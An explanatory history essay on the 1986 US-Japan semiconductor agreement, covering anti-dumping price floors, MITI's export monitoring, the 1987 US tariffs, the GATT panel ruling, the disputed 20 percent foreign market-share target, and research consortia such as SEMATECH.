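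Faster data could not settle whether a price below cost was unfair. The Federal Trade Commission (1987) addressed this question in a brief supporting Oki Electric, a Japanese chipmaker that was challenging the duties on 64K DRAMs in court. If less than a tenth of a company's sales in Japan over six months were above cost, Commerce had ignored its prices there and used a constructed value instead. The Commission argued that Congress wanted officials to ask first whether selling below cost was normal business practice. A Senate report had given the example of old models, which companies often have to sell at a loss. In early 1985 the 256K chip was replacing the 64K chip, and demand was much weaker than producers had expected. The Commission said Commerce had never tried to find out whether Oki's prices were normal, though it did not claim to know that they were.

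The objection was sound, and it applied to new chips as well as old ones. Japan later explained to a GATT panel that chipmakers set prices in anticipation of the lower costs they would reach once production grew, so an early price could be below cost without any intention to dump. Commerce could therefore misjudge a company's behaviour even if it had verified the accounts perfectly.

### The promise about other countries

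American chipmakers had also insisted on an end to dumping in the rest of the world, but they got one vague sentence saying that Japan would "monitor, as appropriate, costs and export prices" on chips that its companies exported there.

| | DRAMs and EPROMs sold in the United States | Other listed chips sold in the United States | Chips sold in other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who received the data | Commerce | MITI | MITI |
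| Minimum price | A floor for each company, reset every quarter | Each company's fair value | None stated |
| American access to the data | Direct, with verification twice a year for EPROMs | Only in a new dumping case, if companies cooperated | None |
| Response to low prices | Commerce could act under the dumping law | Consultations of up to 14 days, then action by Japan | General or emergency consultations |

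MITI later denied that it had any duty to prevent dumping in other countries. The Americans pointed out that the same sentence gave the purpose of the monitoring as "to prevent dumping". Both readings were possible. Irwin faults the American negotiators for paying too little attention to how Japan would carry out its promises.

MITI had no legal power to set export prices or to order a company to produce less, but it could require information. It did so through the export licences that Japan used to enforce the CoCom rules. GATT's *Japan – Trade in Semi-Conductors* (1988), the report of the panel that later examined the system, describes how this worked. From November 1986, MITI looked at chip prices when it processed licence applications. An exporter who failed to report a price, or reported a false one, risked six months in prison or a fine of up to 200,000 yen, but one who truthfully reported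 a very low price risked only an expression of concern from MITI.

Exporters needed a licence only for shipments worth more than 1 million yen, so some soon got round the system by splitting their orders into smaller ones. In January 1987 MITI lowered the limit to 50,000 yen. The number of applications almost doubled, and some took months to process. Officially these delays had nothing to do with prices, but Irwin writes that they could "unexpectedly arise" for companies that ignored MITI's wishes.

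MITI also published quarterly forecasts of supply and demand and asked companies to produce in line with them. These requests, known as administrative guidance, had no legal force. In February 1987 MITI asked for deeper cuts. Irwin puts the reduction at 10 percent, but Japan said in a paper it gave the United States that April that MITI had sought cuts of 23 percent in the first quarter and 32 percent in the second, both from the level of late 1986.

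The American price floors made MITI's task harder. They reduced Japanese sales in the United States, which left more chips in Japan and lowered prices there. Brokers bought these chips and resold them in Asia, where American buyers were trying to avoid the high prices at home. Some people reportedly flew chips to Canada or Mexico and smuggled them over the border by car. A car boot could hold about 25,000 chips, enough to save a buyer more than $40,000.

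The SIA nevertheless attacked the production cuts, accusing MITI of creating "artificial shortages". It wanted Japanese companies to charge more without selling less. Clyde Prestowitz noted the contradiction, saying that American free-traders had in effect asked the Japanese government to organise a cartel and that MITI had little choice but to do so.

### The tariffs of April 1987

The SIA first complained about dumping in other countries in late October 1986, less than two months after the signing. MITI told companies to stop, but prices in those markets stayed low. At the end of January 1987 the Reagan administration gave Japan 60 days to show that it was enforcing the agreement.

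The evidence against Japan came from the US Commerce Department. The department found that at the end of February Japanese companies were selling DRAMs in other countries at an average of 59.4 percent of fair value, and EPROMs at 63.6 percent. The true gap was smaller if these fair values lagged behind costs, as the American floors did, but a lag would hardly account for all of it. Japan denied any dumping and, according to the GATT panel's report, offered to exchange data with the United States to settle the matter.

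Irwin reports in a footnote that in March 1987 the Central Intelligence Agency lured sales agents of Oki Electric into selling DRAMs in Hong Kong below fair market value, and that American officials then showed the invoices to the Japanese negotiators. Irwin gives no source. Even if the story is accurate, the invoices proved only that one company's agents would accept a low price from a buyer who sought it.

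By then Washington was treating the question as political rather than technical. On 19 March the Senate voted 93 to 0 to urge the administration to enforce the agreement. Officials who had opposed the agreement now supported sanctions, because they feared that Congress would react badly to another failed agreement with Japan. On 17 April Reagan imposed tariffs of 100 percent on $300 million of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. It was the first retaliation of its kind against Japan since the war. The administration chose goods that were made by the main Japanese chip producers and that American customers could easily replace with substitutes, except for laptops. GAO's *International Trade* (1987), published two days before the tariffs, reported that the chip industry supported sanctions as long as they did not hurt American users.

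The agreement allowed emergency consultations and, if those failed, termination at 60 days' notice, but it did not provide for tariffs. The legal basis for the tariffs was the Section 301 case, which Reagan had suspended only for as long as Japan kept its commitments. The United States had consulted and warned Japan, so it did not simply ignore the agreed procedure. But it alone decided whether Japan had complied, using evidence it had collected itself and a standard the agreement did not define. If the negotiators had agreed in 1986 on what counted as dumping in Hong Kong and who should measure it, the two sides might still have quarrelled, but over a narrower question.

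Of the $300 million, the administration attributed $135 million to dumping in other countries and $165 million to slow progress towards the 20 percent target. It lifted the tariffs on $51 million of the dumping share in June 1987, just before a summit of the leading industrial countries, and on the remaining $84 million in November, when it found Japan in full compliance. The tariffs on the other $165 million of goods stayed in place until 1991.

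MITI lacked the power to enforce the agreement until the United States retaliated with tariffs. Japanese companies then followed its guidance more closely. By the end of the agreement's first year, dumping had stopped in the United States and mostly stopped elsewhere. Some MITI officials were reportedly pleased with the tariffs, because they showed the companies what could happen if they disobeyed.

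### The European complaint

European computer and electronics companies had to pay more for Japanese chips under an agreement in which they had no say. The European Community objected as early as October 1986 and, after two rounds of consultations, asked GATT to appoint a panel. It argued that only an importing country could decide whether cheap imports were harming it, and that a country might well prefer the cheap chips. It also suspected that the agreement was meant to raise prices elsewhere so that foreign computer makers would share the disadvantage the price floors had created for their American competitors.

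Singapore told the panel that the price of DRAMs had risen from $1.80 to at least $2.70, and that some deliveries that normally took four to six weeks were taking up to three months. Hong Kong reported that prices of 256K DRAMs had risen 20 to 50 percent between July 1986 and July 1987. The panel treated such figures cautiously because demand and exchange rates had also changed, and it found only "some evidence" that the measures had raised export prices.

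Japan argued that its monitoring was "mere watching". It said that no company had a legal duty to raise its prices, that MITI had never refused a licence because of a low price, and that companies avoided dumping in their own interest. This was hard to reconcile with the paper Japan had given the United States in April 1987, when it was trying to avoid the tariffs. In that paper, which the panel quoted at length, Japan took credit for "recently-ordered production cut-backs" and for stricter licensing that kept exporters from selling below cost.

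The panel held that requests without legal force could count as government restrictions if companies had enough reason to comply and the result depended on what the government did. It found that both conditions were met. Companies knew what Japan had promised the United States and that MITI had the data to identify anyone who sold below cost. In late 1986, when MITI was applying less pressure, they had gone on producing and selling freely. The panel concluded in March 1988 that the requests, price reports and forecasts together formed "a coherent system" for restricting exports, which broke GATT's rules. It also ruled against the licensing delays of up to three months. Japan had already separated price reports from licences in November 1987, when it revised its export law after the Toshiba Machine affair.

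The ruling did not affect the price floors in the United States, because the Community had complained only about other markets. The panel faulted Japan for requiring exporters to report their prices to a ministry that was pressing them to charge more, but it did not object to data collection itself.

Within weeks, American and Japanese officials were discussing whether to revise the agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan, U.S. Consider Revising Microchip Pact*. GATT's council adopted the panel's report on 4 May 1988 (Raghavan 1988, *Semi-Conductor Panel Report Adopted, But...*). Irwin writes that Japan then announced an end to the monitoring, but Japan seems to have kept a weaker form of it. *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring* (Raghavan 1989) reports that in March 1989 Japan's ambassador told the council that his government would collect export prices only after the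 chips had left the country. MITI would still know what companies had charged, but it could no longer hold up a shipment while it checked the price.

Later in 1989 the Community made its own agreement with Japan, which set minimum prices for Japanese chips sold in Europe. The Community had apparently objected less to price floors than to the United States and Japan arranging them without it.

### Dearer chips and the people who profited

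Computer sales picked up again in 1988 and memory chips ran short. American buyers had paid about $2.20 for a 256K DRAM in late 1986. Two years later they were paying $3.50, at a stage when a chip's price normally fell. Long-term supply prices in Japan barely changed.

Irwin attributes most of the increase to demand, but also blames the production cuts, which had discouraged companies from building new capacity. Price floors alone cannot explain the rise in DRAM prices, because EPROMs had floors too and their price did not jump. American companies had stayed in the EPROM market, so Japanese producers had less power over it. From 1989, American DRAM prices were well above the estimated floors, even though MITI was intervening less.

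Prices may have been above the floors because Japanese companies had learned under the agreement to limit production together. The economist Kenneth Flamm, whom Irwin cites, noted that before 1986 they seemed to have done this only when trade friction led officials to step in, as in 1982. Under the agreement, officials had been bringing them together every quarter to discuss supply and demand. A shortage could also explain the prices, and the evidence Irwin presents doesn't show how much each contributed.

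Japanese producers gained the most. Market analysts quoted by Flamm estimated that Japanese companies made $1.2 billion in profit on one-megabit DRAMs in 1988. If the United States had imposed duties instead, much of the extra money would have gone to the US Treasury. Under the agreement, Japanese companies kept it and could spend it on research and new plant, the opposite of what the SIA had wanted.

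High prices also attracted new competitors. The South Korean companies Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai, which the agreement did not cover, entered the market faster than they otherwise would have. Samsung later overtook Toshiba as the world's largest DRAM producer. In June 1989 several American companies, with IBM's support, tried to set up a joint DRAM manufacturer called U.S. Memories. It collapsed in January 1990 because it could not raise enough money and because big buyers such as Apple and Sun Microsystems would not commit to buying its chips.

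Texas Instruments and Micron, the two American merchant firms still making DRAMs, did very well. DRAMs reportedly made up as much as 60 percent of Texas Instruments' profits in 1988, and Micron's sales grew sixfold between 1986 and 1988. American chip users paid for these gains, according to a rough calculation by Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Elliott that Irwin cites.

| Group | Estimated effect of the agreement |
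|---|---|
| American chip users | Loss of $1.2 billion |
| American chip producers | Gain of $260 million |
| Foreign chip producers | Gain of $835 million |
| American chip workers | About 2,300 more jobs |

Another estimate was that computer makers lost one job for every job the agreement saved in DRAM production. These figures are too rough to rely on heavily. But foreign producers gained about three times as much as American ones, and only a very large error would change which group gained more.

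### The computer makers' revolt

Computer makers had complained about the price floors since September 1986 but achieved little for more than two years. Their main association, the American Electronics Association, also included chipmakers, and another association had Japanese members. The SIA was the only industry body the US Trade Representative consulted on chips.

The shortage of 1988 changed this. Early in 1989 the heads of IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem founded the Computer Systems Policy Project, which took up the 1986 agreement first. Apple, Compaq, Sun and others joined. The group copied the SIA's methods by having chief executives lobby in person and speak for the whole industry. IBM now belonged to both groups.

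The SIA wanted to keep the agreement as it was, while the computer makers wanted to scrap it, or at least its price floors. The computer makers cared little about sales of foreign chips in Japan, as long as any sanctions did not hurt them. The Trade Representative, Carla Hills, could not negotiate with Japan while two powerful American industries disagreed, so her office told them to resolve the dispute themselves.

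In October 1990, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) and the computer makers issued a joint proposal. They called the rules against dumping a "success" and recommended that the Commerce Department stop collecting cost and price data and stop setting price floors for DRAMs and EPROMs. They proposed a faster procedure for new dumping complaints instead. In return, the computer makers supported the SIA on the 20 percent target. Japan and the United States adopted most of this in a new five-year agreement in June 1991, and the United States lifted the last of its 1987 tariffs.

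Chip buyers brought the checks to an end because the prices that the checks protected were too high. Neither government seems to have ended them because of a leak or a refusal to let inspectors in. The people who designed the system in 1986 had consulted American chip producers in the next room but left out nearly everyone who bought chips, at home and abroad. This made agreement easier to reach for a time, but it also left the system with few defenders once the costs became obvious.

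In December 1996 the two countries' chip industries agreed to keep part of this approach. Companies would go on collecting their own cost and price data, and would hand it over within 14 days if anyone filed a new dumping complaint. This took much less work than setting price floors every quarter, because the data stayed with the companies until there was a dispute.

A case against South Korean chipmakers shows how much accused companies could gain by disclosing their real costs. Micron accused the Korean companies of dumping DRAMs in April 1992, and Commerce based its preliminary dumping margins on Micron's own information, putting Samsung's at 87.40 percent. The Korean government offered an agreement like Japan's, with price monitoring and more sales for American chipmakers in Korea, but Micron opposed it and Washington did not pursue it. The Korean companies then supplied their production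 costs, and Samsung's final margin was 0.74 percent. Goldstar's fell from 52.41 to 4.97 percent, although Hyundai's rose slightly.

### Did the agreement help the chipmakers?

Irwin concludes that the agreement had little to do with the American industry's recovery. He thinks American companies did well to give up DRAMs, because demand for memory chips grew by only about 7 percent a year from 1988 to 1992, while demand for microprocessors and similar chips, which earned higher profits, grew by more than 20 percent. He also doubts the basis for checking prices in other countries, since nobody had proved dumping there and the United States had no authority to police it. He grants that American and Japanese companies cooperated more after 1986, including in joint ventures.

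The SIA judged the agreement much more favorably. It defended the agreement in a 1990 report subtitled "a deal is a deal", and signed the joint statement that called the rules on dumping a success. That statement is weak evidence that the rules worked, because it was part of a bargain, and calling the price floors a success let the SIA give them up without embarrassment. But the SIA could fairly point out that Japanese companies had stopped selling below fair value in the United States, which was the purpose of the floors.

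The figures for Texas Instruments and Micron come from the economist Laura Tyson, who was sympathetic to the industry and later chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under President Clinton. They are probably the best evidence in the agreement's favour. Two American companies were still making DRAMs for sale, both at a profit, which mattered to anyone who shared the Defense Science Board's fear of depending on foreign memory chips. It is harder to say how much the agreement contributed, since DRAMs were scarce in 1988 and almost anyone selling them made money. Flamm's work is more awkward for the agreement's defenders, because he described restraint and profits among the Japanese producers.

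The agreement is easier to defend for EPROMs than for DRAMs. American companies still made EPROMs, so a floor under Japanese prices protected them, and competition among them kept prices from soaring. The DRAM floors came after most American companies had left that market. Andrew Dick, an economist who commented on Irwin's longer study, added that the chipmakers had won less than they seemed to, because computer makers and foreign governments undid the price rules within five years.

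## Why did the two sides count the 20 percent share differently?

The computer makers got rid of the price floors in 1991, but they did not object to the 1986 agreement's other half, which promised more foreign chip sales in Japan. That promise centred on a secret side letter that gave a figure of 20 percent but no method for calculating it. As the agreement neared its end, the Americans put the foreign share of Japan's chip market at 13.1 percent and the Japanese put it at 17.9 percent, according to Tech Monitor. The American figure was about a third below the target, while the Japanese figure was only about a tenth below.

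### What Japan signed

The negotiators chose their verbs carefully in *The U.S.-Japan Agreement of 1986 on Semiconductor Products, Side Letter* (1986). Japan "recognizes" the American industry's "expectation" that within five years companies with foreign capital would have a share of Japan's chip market "at least slightly above 20 percent". It also "considers that this can be realized and welcomes its realization". The outcome was to depend on competition, the foreign companies' sales efforts, Japanese users' purchasing efforts, and the efforts of both governments. Of these, the Japanese government directly controlled only its own efforts.

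In the next paragraph, Japan made firmer commitments to encourage Japanese users to buy more foreign chips, set up an organisation to help foreign companies sell, and promote long-term relationships between buyers and suppliers. Japan could keep all of these commitments and the foreign share could still fall short of 20 percent.

The SIA had wanted something much firmer. Studies it had commissioned put its members' natural share of an open Japanese market at 24 to 40 percent. Irwin reports that early in 1986 MITI offered SIA members a guarantee that Japan's five largest chip users would buy 20 percent of their chips from American suppliers by 1990. The SIA refused because this would have raised its members' share of the whole market by only four points, to about 13 percent. Later figures were consistent with that estimate. *The 1991 U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement* (Bartl 1992) reports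 that by mid-1989 the five major Japanese electronics companies were buying 20 percent of their chips from foreign suppliers, while the foreign share of the whole market was between 12 and 14 percent. The SIA's refusal shows that it knew in 1986 how much depended on which market the 20 percent referred to, yet the agreement it accepted had no formula for calculating the share.

Clyde Prestowitz later claimed that American negotiators could never ask for a market share because their free-trade principles forbade it. Irwin disagrees, reporting that Clayton Yeutter, the US Trade Representative, explicitly asked the MITI minister for 20 percent in Tokyo on 28 May 1986. But an open promise would have embarrassed both governments. The Reagan administration opposed "managed trade", in which governments rather than buyers decide market shares. The EIAJ had strongly objected to guaranteeing the Americans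 a share, and MITI had no power to make private companies buy foreign chips. Reserving a share for one country would also have broken GATT's rule of equal treatment for all members, which is why the text refers to "foreign" rather than American companies. A vague, secret letter gave the SIA the 20 percent figure it wanted and let both governments deny that they had divided up the market.

The *Financial Times* published part of the secret letter before the negotiators had finished, although Yeutter's office withheld it from other American agencies. Official secrecy still affected the European Community's complaint to GATT that Japan had reserved a share of its market for the Americans. Kaufman explains in *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement* that both governments denied that a target existed, and that the panel rejected the complaint for lack of evidence. Secrecy also weakened the American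 position, because Washington was holding Japan to a text it could not show in public.

By 1991 the United States maintained that Japan had guaranteed the 20 percent share, while Japan insisted that it had only agreed to support an American goal. Senators firmly held the American view at a Finance Committee hearing that March (*Renewal of the United States-Japan Semiconductor Agreement*, 1991). Max Baucus, who chaired the hearing, complained that Japan had "failed to live up to its commitments" and wanted to keep the remaining 1987 tariffs until Japan met the target. Charles Grassley reckoned that reaching 13 percent out of 20 meant Japan had kept about two-thirds of the agreement.

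Neither reading fits the letter well. Japan could hardly have guaranteed a result that depended on how hard American companies tried to sell. But it did more than express a hope, since it called the figure achievable and named its own efforts among the causes. In the main agreement, both governments also expected access to improve in a "gradual and steady" way. Most of the improvement came in the last two years, so the Americans had a fair complaint about the early years even without a guarantee.

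### One market, two percentages

The largest known difference between the counts came from chips that IBM made in America and shipped to its subsidiary IBM Japan. Japan counted these shipments as foreign sales, which Tech Monitor thought "fair enough". The United States left them out because the chips never left the company. According to Bartl, MITI's method under the 1991 agreement also included chips that American companies made in Japan for their own use and chips that Japanese companies made but sold under an American company's name.

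The two sides also had to decide how big the whole market was. Critics of the SIA, cited by Kaufman, noted that its statistics included the chips Japanese companies made for their own products but left out the chips IBM made for its own. Irwin puts the Japanese companies' in-house chips at a quarter of Japanese consumption.

This example uses invented sales figures, in millions of dollars, to show how these choices could produce the two 1991 percentages.

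| | American count | Japanese count |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign companies' sales to other companies in Japan | 131, foreign | 131, foreign |
| Foreign companies' chips for their own use in Japan, such as IBM's | Left out | 40, foreign |
| Japanese-made chips sold under American names | 15, Japanese | 15, foreign |
| All other chips from Japanese companies | 854, Japanese | 854, Japanese |
| Whole market | 1,000 | 1,040 |
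| Foreign share | 131 ÷ 1,000 = 13.1 percent | 186 ÷ 1,040 = 17.9 percent |

The American count treated own-use chips differently depending on who made them. In the example, counting them for every company, and leaving the American-branded chips on the Japanese side, gives a foreign share of 171 out of 1,040, or 16.4 percent. If the count instead excluded all own-use chips, and 250 of the Japanese companies' chips were for their own use, the foreign share would be 131 out of 750, or 17.5 percent. Either consistent method gives a share closer to the Japanese figure than to the American one. Irwin similarly says that in 1985 foreign companies would have had nearly 20 percent of a market without own-use chips. His other figures, an American share of 11 percent and own-use chips at a quarter of consumption, suggest a share nearer 15 percent.

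Still, the American method was defensible. The SIA's complaint was that Japanese companies would not buy foreign chips. IBM Japan's use of IBM chips had no bearing on that, but a Japanese company's decision to make a chip instead of buying one was part of the complaint. Kaufman adds that most American chipmakers were small and independent while the Japanese ones belonged to large industrial groups, so any definition of the open market would favour one side.

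Each side could find support in the side letter. It referred to "sales in Japan of foreign capital-affiliated companies", which favoured Japan on the American-branded chips, because an American company sold them, whoever had made them. It was unclear whether IBM "sold" chips to its own subsidiary. The negotiators could have settled this as a technical point in July 1986, but five years later each government knew which answer would help its case.

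### The formulas of 1991

Both governments had relied on estimates under the 1986 agreement. Under the new agreement, American and other foreign chipmakers reported their sales in Japan directly to the US government, and the two governments verified the data together. These sales were the numerator of the foreign share, and MITI calculated the denominator, the size of the whole market. A footnote in the agreement, which *International Legal Materials* reprinted as *Japan-United States* (1992), required the numerator and denominator to value products consistently. It left the method of adjustment to be discussed after the Americans had written a manual.

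The governments agreed on the formula each would use but not on a single figure, and MITI's still included its two extra kinds of chip. Even so, the new rules brought the figures closer together. The Japanese figure dropped from 19 percent to 16, while the American one for the spring of 1991 rose from about 13 percent to 14.7, though actual purchases had not changed. By early 1992 the gap was about two points. Bartl expected Washington to treat its own figure as the real one and MITI to keep publicising the higher one.

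The new agreement stated the target openly and set a new deadline at the end of 1992. Japan again used the verbs "recognise", "consider" and "welcome", but this time the two governments added that the figure was "neither a guarantee, a ceiling nor a floor". Japan had been willing to accept a target on those terms if the United States dropped the last of the 1987 tariffs, which it did. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that Carla Hills, Yeutter's successor, then announced that the agreement "reaffirms and clarifies Japan's commitments". The two governments had largely settled how to count the share, but they still described the promise differently.

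### How the share reached 20 percent

The figures up to 1991 in this table are the SIA's, recalculated with the American formula of that year.

| Date | Foreign share of Japan's chip market |
|---|---|
| 1986 | 8.5 percent |
| End of 1989 | 13.5 percent |
| 1990 | Peak of 15.5 percent, 14.0 by the end of the year |
| Last quarter of 1991 | 14.4 percent |
| Last quarter of 1992 | 20.2 percent |
| 1993 | Just under 20 percent; 19.2 in one quarter |
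| 1996 | More than 29 percent |

Hardly anyone had expected Japan to meet the deadline. In 1992, Bartl thought it unlikely. The share then fell below 20 percent again, and in March 1994 the United States threatened to act quickly on sanctions if chip imports did not rise. The threat was hard to reconcile with the agreement, under which the figure was not a floor.

The choice of formula mattered more in late 1992 than in 1991, when Japan had missed the target by either count. The change in the American formula had added almost two points to the share, so the old formula might well have shown a miss in late 1992. If MITI's figure was still about two points above the American one, Japan could say that the share was over 20 percent throughout the period when Washington was threatening Japan.

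Irwin credits the rise to MITI's pressure on Japanese buyers and to a greater American presence in Japan. He finds little evidence for a third explanation, that Japanese demand had shifted towards microprocessors and other chips that American companies made best. Kenneth Flamm tested that explanation by looking at different types of chip. Hart writes in *Flawed policy*, a review of Flamm's book, that American sales in Japan improved across all of them, which a shift towards microprocessors would not explain. Hart cautions that better American manufacturing, helped by the SEMATECH consortium, might also have been responsible. In *Stylized Facts of Firm-Level Investment Behavior in the Semiconductor Industry*, Parsons (1999) accepts Flamm's finding but thinks it hard to separate the effects of government intervention from those of a fast-changing market. He also notes that only about 85 percent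 of the foreign share in late 1992 was American.

The timing suggests that buyers were under pressure and hurried to reach 20 percent. The share rose by about six points in the five years to the end of 1991, then by another six in the year before the deadline, and fell back afterward. Some Japanese had earlier admitted privately to Tech Monitor that the share would not have reached even 13.1 percent without the agreement.

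Pressure explains less of what happened afterwards. Nobody had set a target of 29 percent, and by 1996 Japanese companies were buying far more than they needed to satisfy Washington. The Heritage Foundation's *Let the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement Expire* credits private companies that chose to work together, but Kaufman argues that Japanese companies became eager for such alliances only because of American trade pressure. Both could be right if companies that started buying under pressure found suppliers they wanted to keep.

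Japanese participants remembered the target with some bitterness. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The Absurd "20% Share Problem"* attributes the "miraculous" result entirely to the painful efforts of Japanese buyers. It describes a purchasing manager at a large car company who said he had to buy foreign chips because the government asked him to, even if they ended up "thrown into the ocean". The page is a recollection rather than careful history. It mistakenly says the negotiators of 1986 concluded the 1991 agreement, and it leaves out the American sales effort. But it supports the view that MITI's requests changed what companies bought.

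The EIAJ had made a more reasoned objection in 1989, that the target required Japanese companies to buy products hardly any American company offered. Makers of consumer electronics bought 41 percent of the chips sold in Japan, and American companies made few of the chips they needed. To reach the target without those customers, American companies would have to win 40 percent of sales to makers of computers and other equipment. Much of that demand was for memory chips, which most American companies had stopped making.

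### The argument over numerical targets

Supporters of a target replied that without one there would have been nothing to measure. Baucus told the Senate hearing that the industry credited the 20 percent figure with almost all the progress in Japan, and that Japan would otherwise still be insisting its market was open. The two countries had already tried an agreement with no target in 1983, when MITI promised to encourage purchases of American chips, but it achieved little.

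The critics objected to governments choosing market shares at all. The Cato Institute thought American companies often wanted Washington's help to make up for having neglected Japan. The argument became more pressing in 1993, when the Clinton administration sought similar targets for cars, car parts, telecommunications and insurance. The Heritage Foundation's *A U.S. Strategy Toward Trade With Japan That Will Work* objected that officials would have to decide which industries would do best abroad. Kaufman doubted that such targets were legal under GATT. He also thought 20 percent might be too low, because the head of the SIA was by then arguing that American chips sold so well elsewhere that a share of 19.2 percent proved the market was still closed.

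At the 1991 hearing Lloyd Bentsen, the committee's chairman, said he wanted any agreement with Japan to have "hard numbers where there is no illusion" about whether Japan had kept it. The United States had had such a number since 1986, but it lacked an agreed list of the sales that counted and a clear statement of what Japan had to do if the number fell short. Omitting these terms let the two governments sign before the deadline, and the target probably increased American sales. But the omissions also let each government choose the count that suited it once the results were coming in. They could have avoided much of this by publishing both counts from the start and watching whether both rose.

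By 1996 the foreign share was so far above 20 percent that the choice of formula hardly mattered. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in *The Japan-U.S. Semiconductor Arrangement* that the agreement had "completed its role" and did not need to be renewed.

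## Did rival companies share technology and data?

The 20 percent target pushed Japanese companies to buy more American chips, but they could do that without sharing technology. Sharing technology is riskier because a competitor may use what it learns to win customers. Chipmakers in the 1980s often took that risk. They worked with rivals at home, usually with government money, and with rivals across the Pacific when each side had something the other lacked.

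### Japan's VLSI project

Japan's VLSI project, which MITI organised from 1976 to 1980, was the model for much of this cooperation. VLSI, or very large-scale integration, means packing many thousands of transistors onto one chip. Five competitors took part: Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba. Estimates of the project's cost range from Irwin's $200 million to about $300 million, of which the government paid about two-fifths.

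The companies did less of the work jointly than the project's reputation suggests. About 100 researchers from the five companies and a government laboratory worked together in Kawasaki, but most of the money went to laboratories run by two groups. Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi formed one group, and NEC and Toshiba formed the other. The shared laboratory worked mainly on problems that all five companies faced, such as drawing finer circuit patterns and improving silicon wafers, while the companies kept their product designs to themselves.

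The project's funding may have helped the companies as much as the sharing did. According to the National Research Council's *U.S.-Japan Strategic Alliances in the Semiconductor Industry* (1992), government money reached them during a recession, when they might otherwise have cut research. They had also publicly committed to the government to do the work, so they could not easily cancel it. Because the money came through corporate headquarters, chip research stayed a high priority at each company.

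In the 1986 agreement, Japan promised to open government-sponsored research to foreign-owned chip companies established in Japan, on the same terms as Japanese ones. The promise referred to recommendations made in February 1983 by the US–Japan Work Group on High Technology Industries, the joint body of officials that had dealt with the earlier chip slump. Both governments also reaffirmed that foreign companies should have "full and equitable access" to patents from government-sponsored research. A year later, the United States began funding a research programme that foreign companies could not join.

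### The law of 1984 and SEMATECH

American chipmakers had been wary of joint research because competitors who met to plan it risked an antitrust suit, and a company that lost could owe three times the damage it had caused. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 reduced the risk by requiring courts to weigh a research venture's benefits against any harm to competition. Companies that registered their venture with the government were also liable only for the actual damage.

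Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, describe SEMATECH as perhaps the most significant private research consortium formed in the United States in the nearly two decades after that law. They write that the VLSI project partly inspired SEMATECH's structure, and that the Defense Science Board's warning about national security was important in winning it federal money. The 14 founding members included Intel, AMD, Motorola, Texas Instruments and Micron, as well as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, which were large users of chips.

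According to Irwin and Klenow's *High-tech R&D subsidies* (1996), each SEMATECH member paid 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. The maximum favoured the largest companies, and smaller ones such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford the fees or spare their best engineers. The Pentagon paid just under half of an annual budget of roughly $200 million. The National Academies' *Global Dimensions* puts SEMATECH's funding at $850 million for 1989 to 1996.

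SEMATECH tested manufacturing equipment and methods at a plant in Austin, Texas, but did not design chips or make them for sale. About 220 of the 400 technical staff there were on loan from member companies for 6 to 30 months. Executives told government auditors that personal contact was the easiest way to pass on what SEMATECH had learned. By the early 1990s, the consortium was holding more than 200 meetings a year on chip manufacturing, according to CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act*. Before SEMATECH, manufacturing staff from different companies had no forum for exchanging information and agreeing on what they needed from suppliers.

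Only American-owned companies could join SEMATECH. In 1988 it turned away a Japanese company with operations in the United States (Hitachi according to Irwin and Klenow, NEC according to Flamm and Wang). The consortium also restricted what outsiders, including American ones, could learn. At first, suppliers that developed equipment with its help could not sell that equipment to non-members for a year. Members had exclusive use of its research results for two years, after which other American companies could license them cheaply. This was hard to reconcile with the 1986 pledge on patents, if research half funded by the government counted as "government-sponsored".

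The consortium's exclusion of foreign companies is the clearest example from these years of techno-nationalism preventing companies from sharing research. But rivalry with Japan had also helped to create the consortium, and American companies probably shared more with each other because of it. Members could still work with foreign companies elsewhere. Motorola, for example, was making chips with Toshiba in Japan while it belonged to the consortium.

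### From rivals to suppliers, and then to foreigners

SEMATECH's members had planned to research chipmaking together, but the consortium soon spent more of its money on the companies that supplied their machines. In 1989 it put less than $30 million into projects with equipment makers. By 1991 the figure was about $130 million, out of a budget of $233 million.

One likely reason is that competitors found it easier to discuss a supplier's machine than their own production methods. They all needed better machines, and a company could help specify one without revealing how it would use it. CSIS adds that American suppliers were in decline and had long had poor relations with the chipmakers. SEMATECH got its members to agree on what a new machine should do, then helped suppliers pay to develop it. This approach did not always work. GCA, an American maker of machines that print circuit patterns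 on wafers, closed down despite a $75 million investment.

LSI Logic and Micron withdrew from SEMATECH in January 1992, and Harris a year later. They complained that it had been set up to develop processes for more advanced chips but was now giving cash to equipment companies.

SEMATECH opened to foreign companies in stages. In 1995 it decided to work with them to prepare for larger, 300 mm wafers. Federal funding ended in 1996, which removed the main political reason to keep them out. SEMATECH created a separate international organisation in 1998 and merged into it the following year as International SEMATECH. By the time Flamm and Wang wrote, it had eight American members and five foreign ones. Japanese companies mostly worked through their own new consortia, which SEMATECH had partly inspired. One of these, Selete, also admitted Samsung. Consortia in both countries had therefore begun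 to admit foreign competitors, though American and Japanese chipmakers still did much of their joint research separately from each other.

### How much did SEMATECH's members gain?

Joint research through SEMATECH could have raised or lowered its members' total research spending. Some research helps a company's competitors almost as much as the company itself, so each company has a reason to let others pay for it. If SEMATECH committed its members to paying for more of this research, their spending should have risen. But if they had each been paying for the same work separately, sharing it would have let them spend less and still learn as much.

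Irwin and Klenow tested this with the accounts of 71 American companies from 1970 to 1993, six of which had belonged to SEMATECH. They compared research spending as a share of sales, adjusting for each company's age, its usual level of spending, its spending the year before, and conditions across the industry. Members spent less than expected, by 1.0 to 1.8 percent of sales. Taking 1.4 percent as typical, they calculated that the members in their sample would have spent $2.5 billion on research in 1991 without SEMATECH, instead of $2.2 billion, a saving of about $300 million a year.

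Their model shows how companies could save so much by sharing research, even if each could use only a little of the joint work. Suppose 14 companies of equal size each pay 1 percent of their sales and the government matches it. The joint budget then equals 28 percent of one company's sales. If each dollar of joint research replaces just 10 cents of a company's own research, the company can cut its own research spending by 2.8 percent of sales. After paying its 1 percent fee, it saves 1.8 percent of sales.

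The model also weakens the case for the subsidy, because if members saved money by sharing, they had good reason to pay for the consortium themselves. The case would be stronger if SEMATECH had led them to do research that benefited everyone but that no company would have paid for alone.

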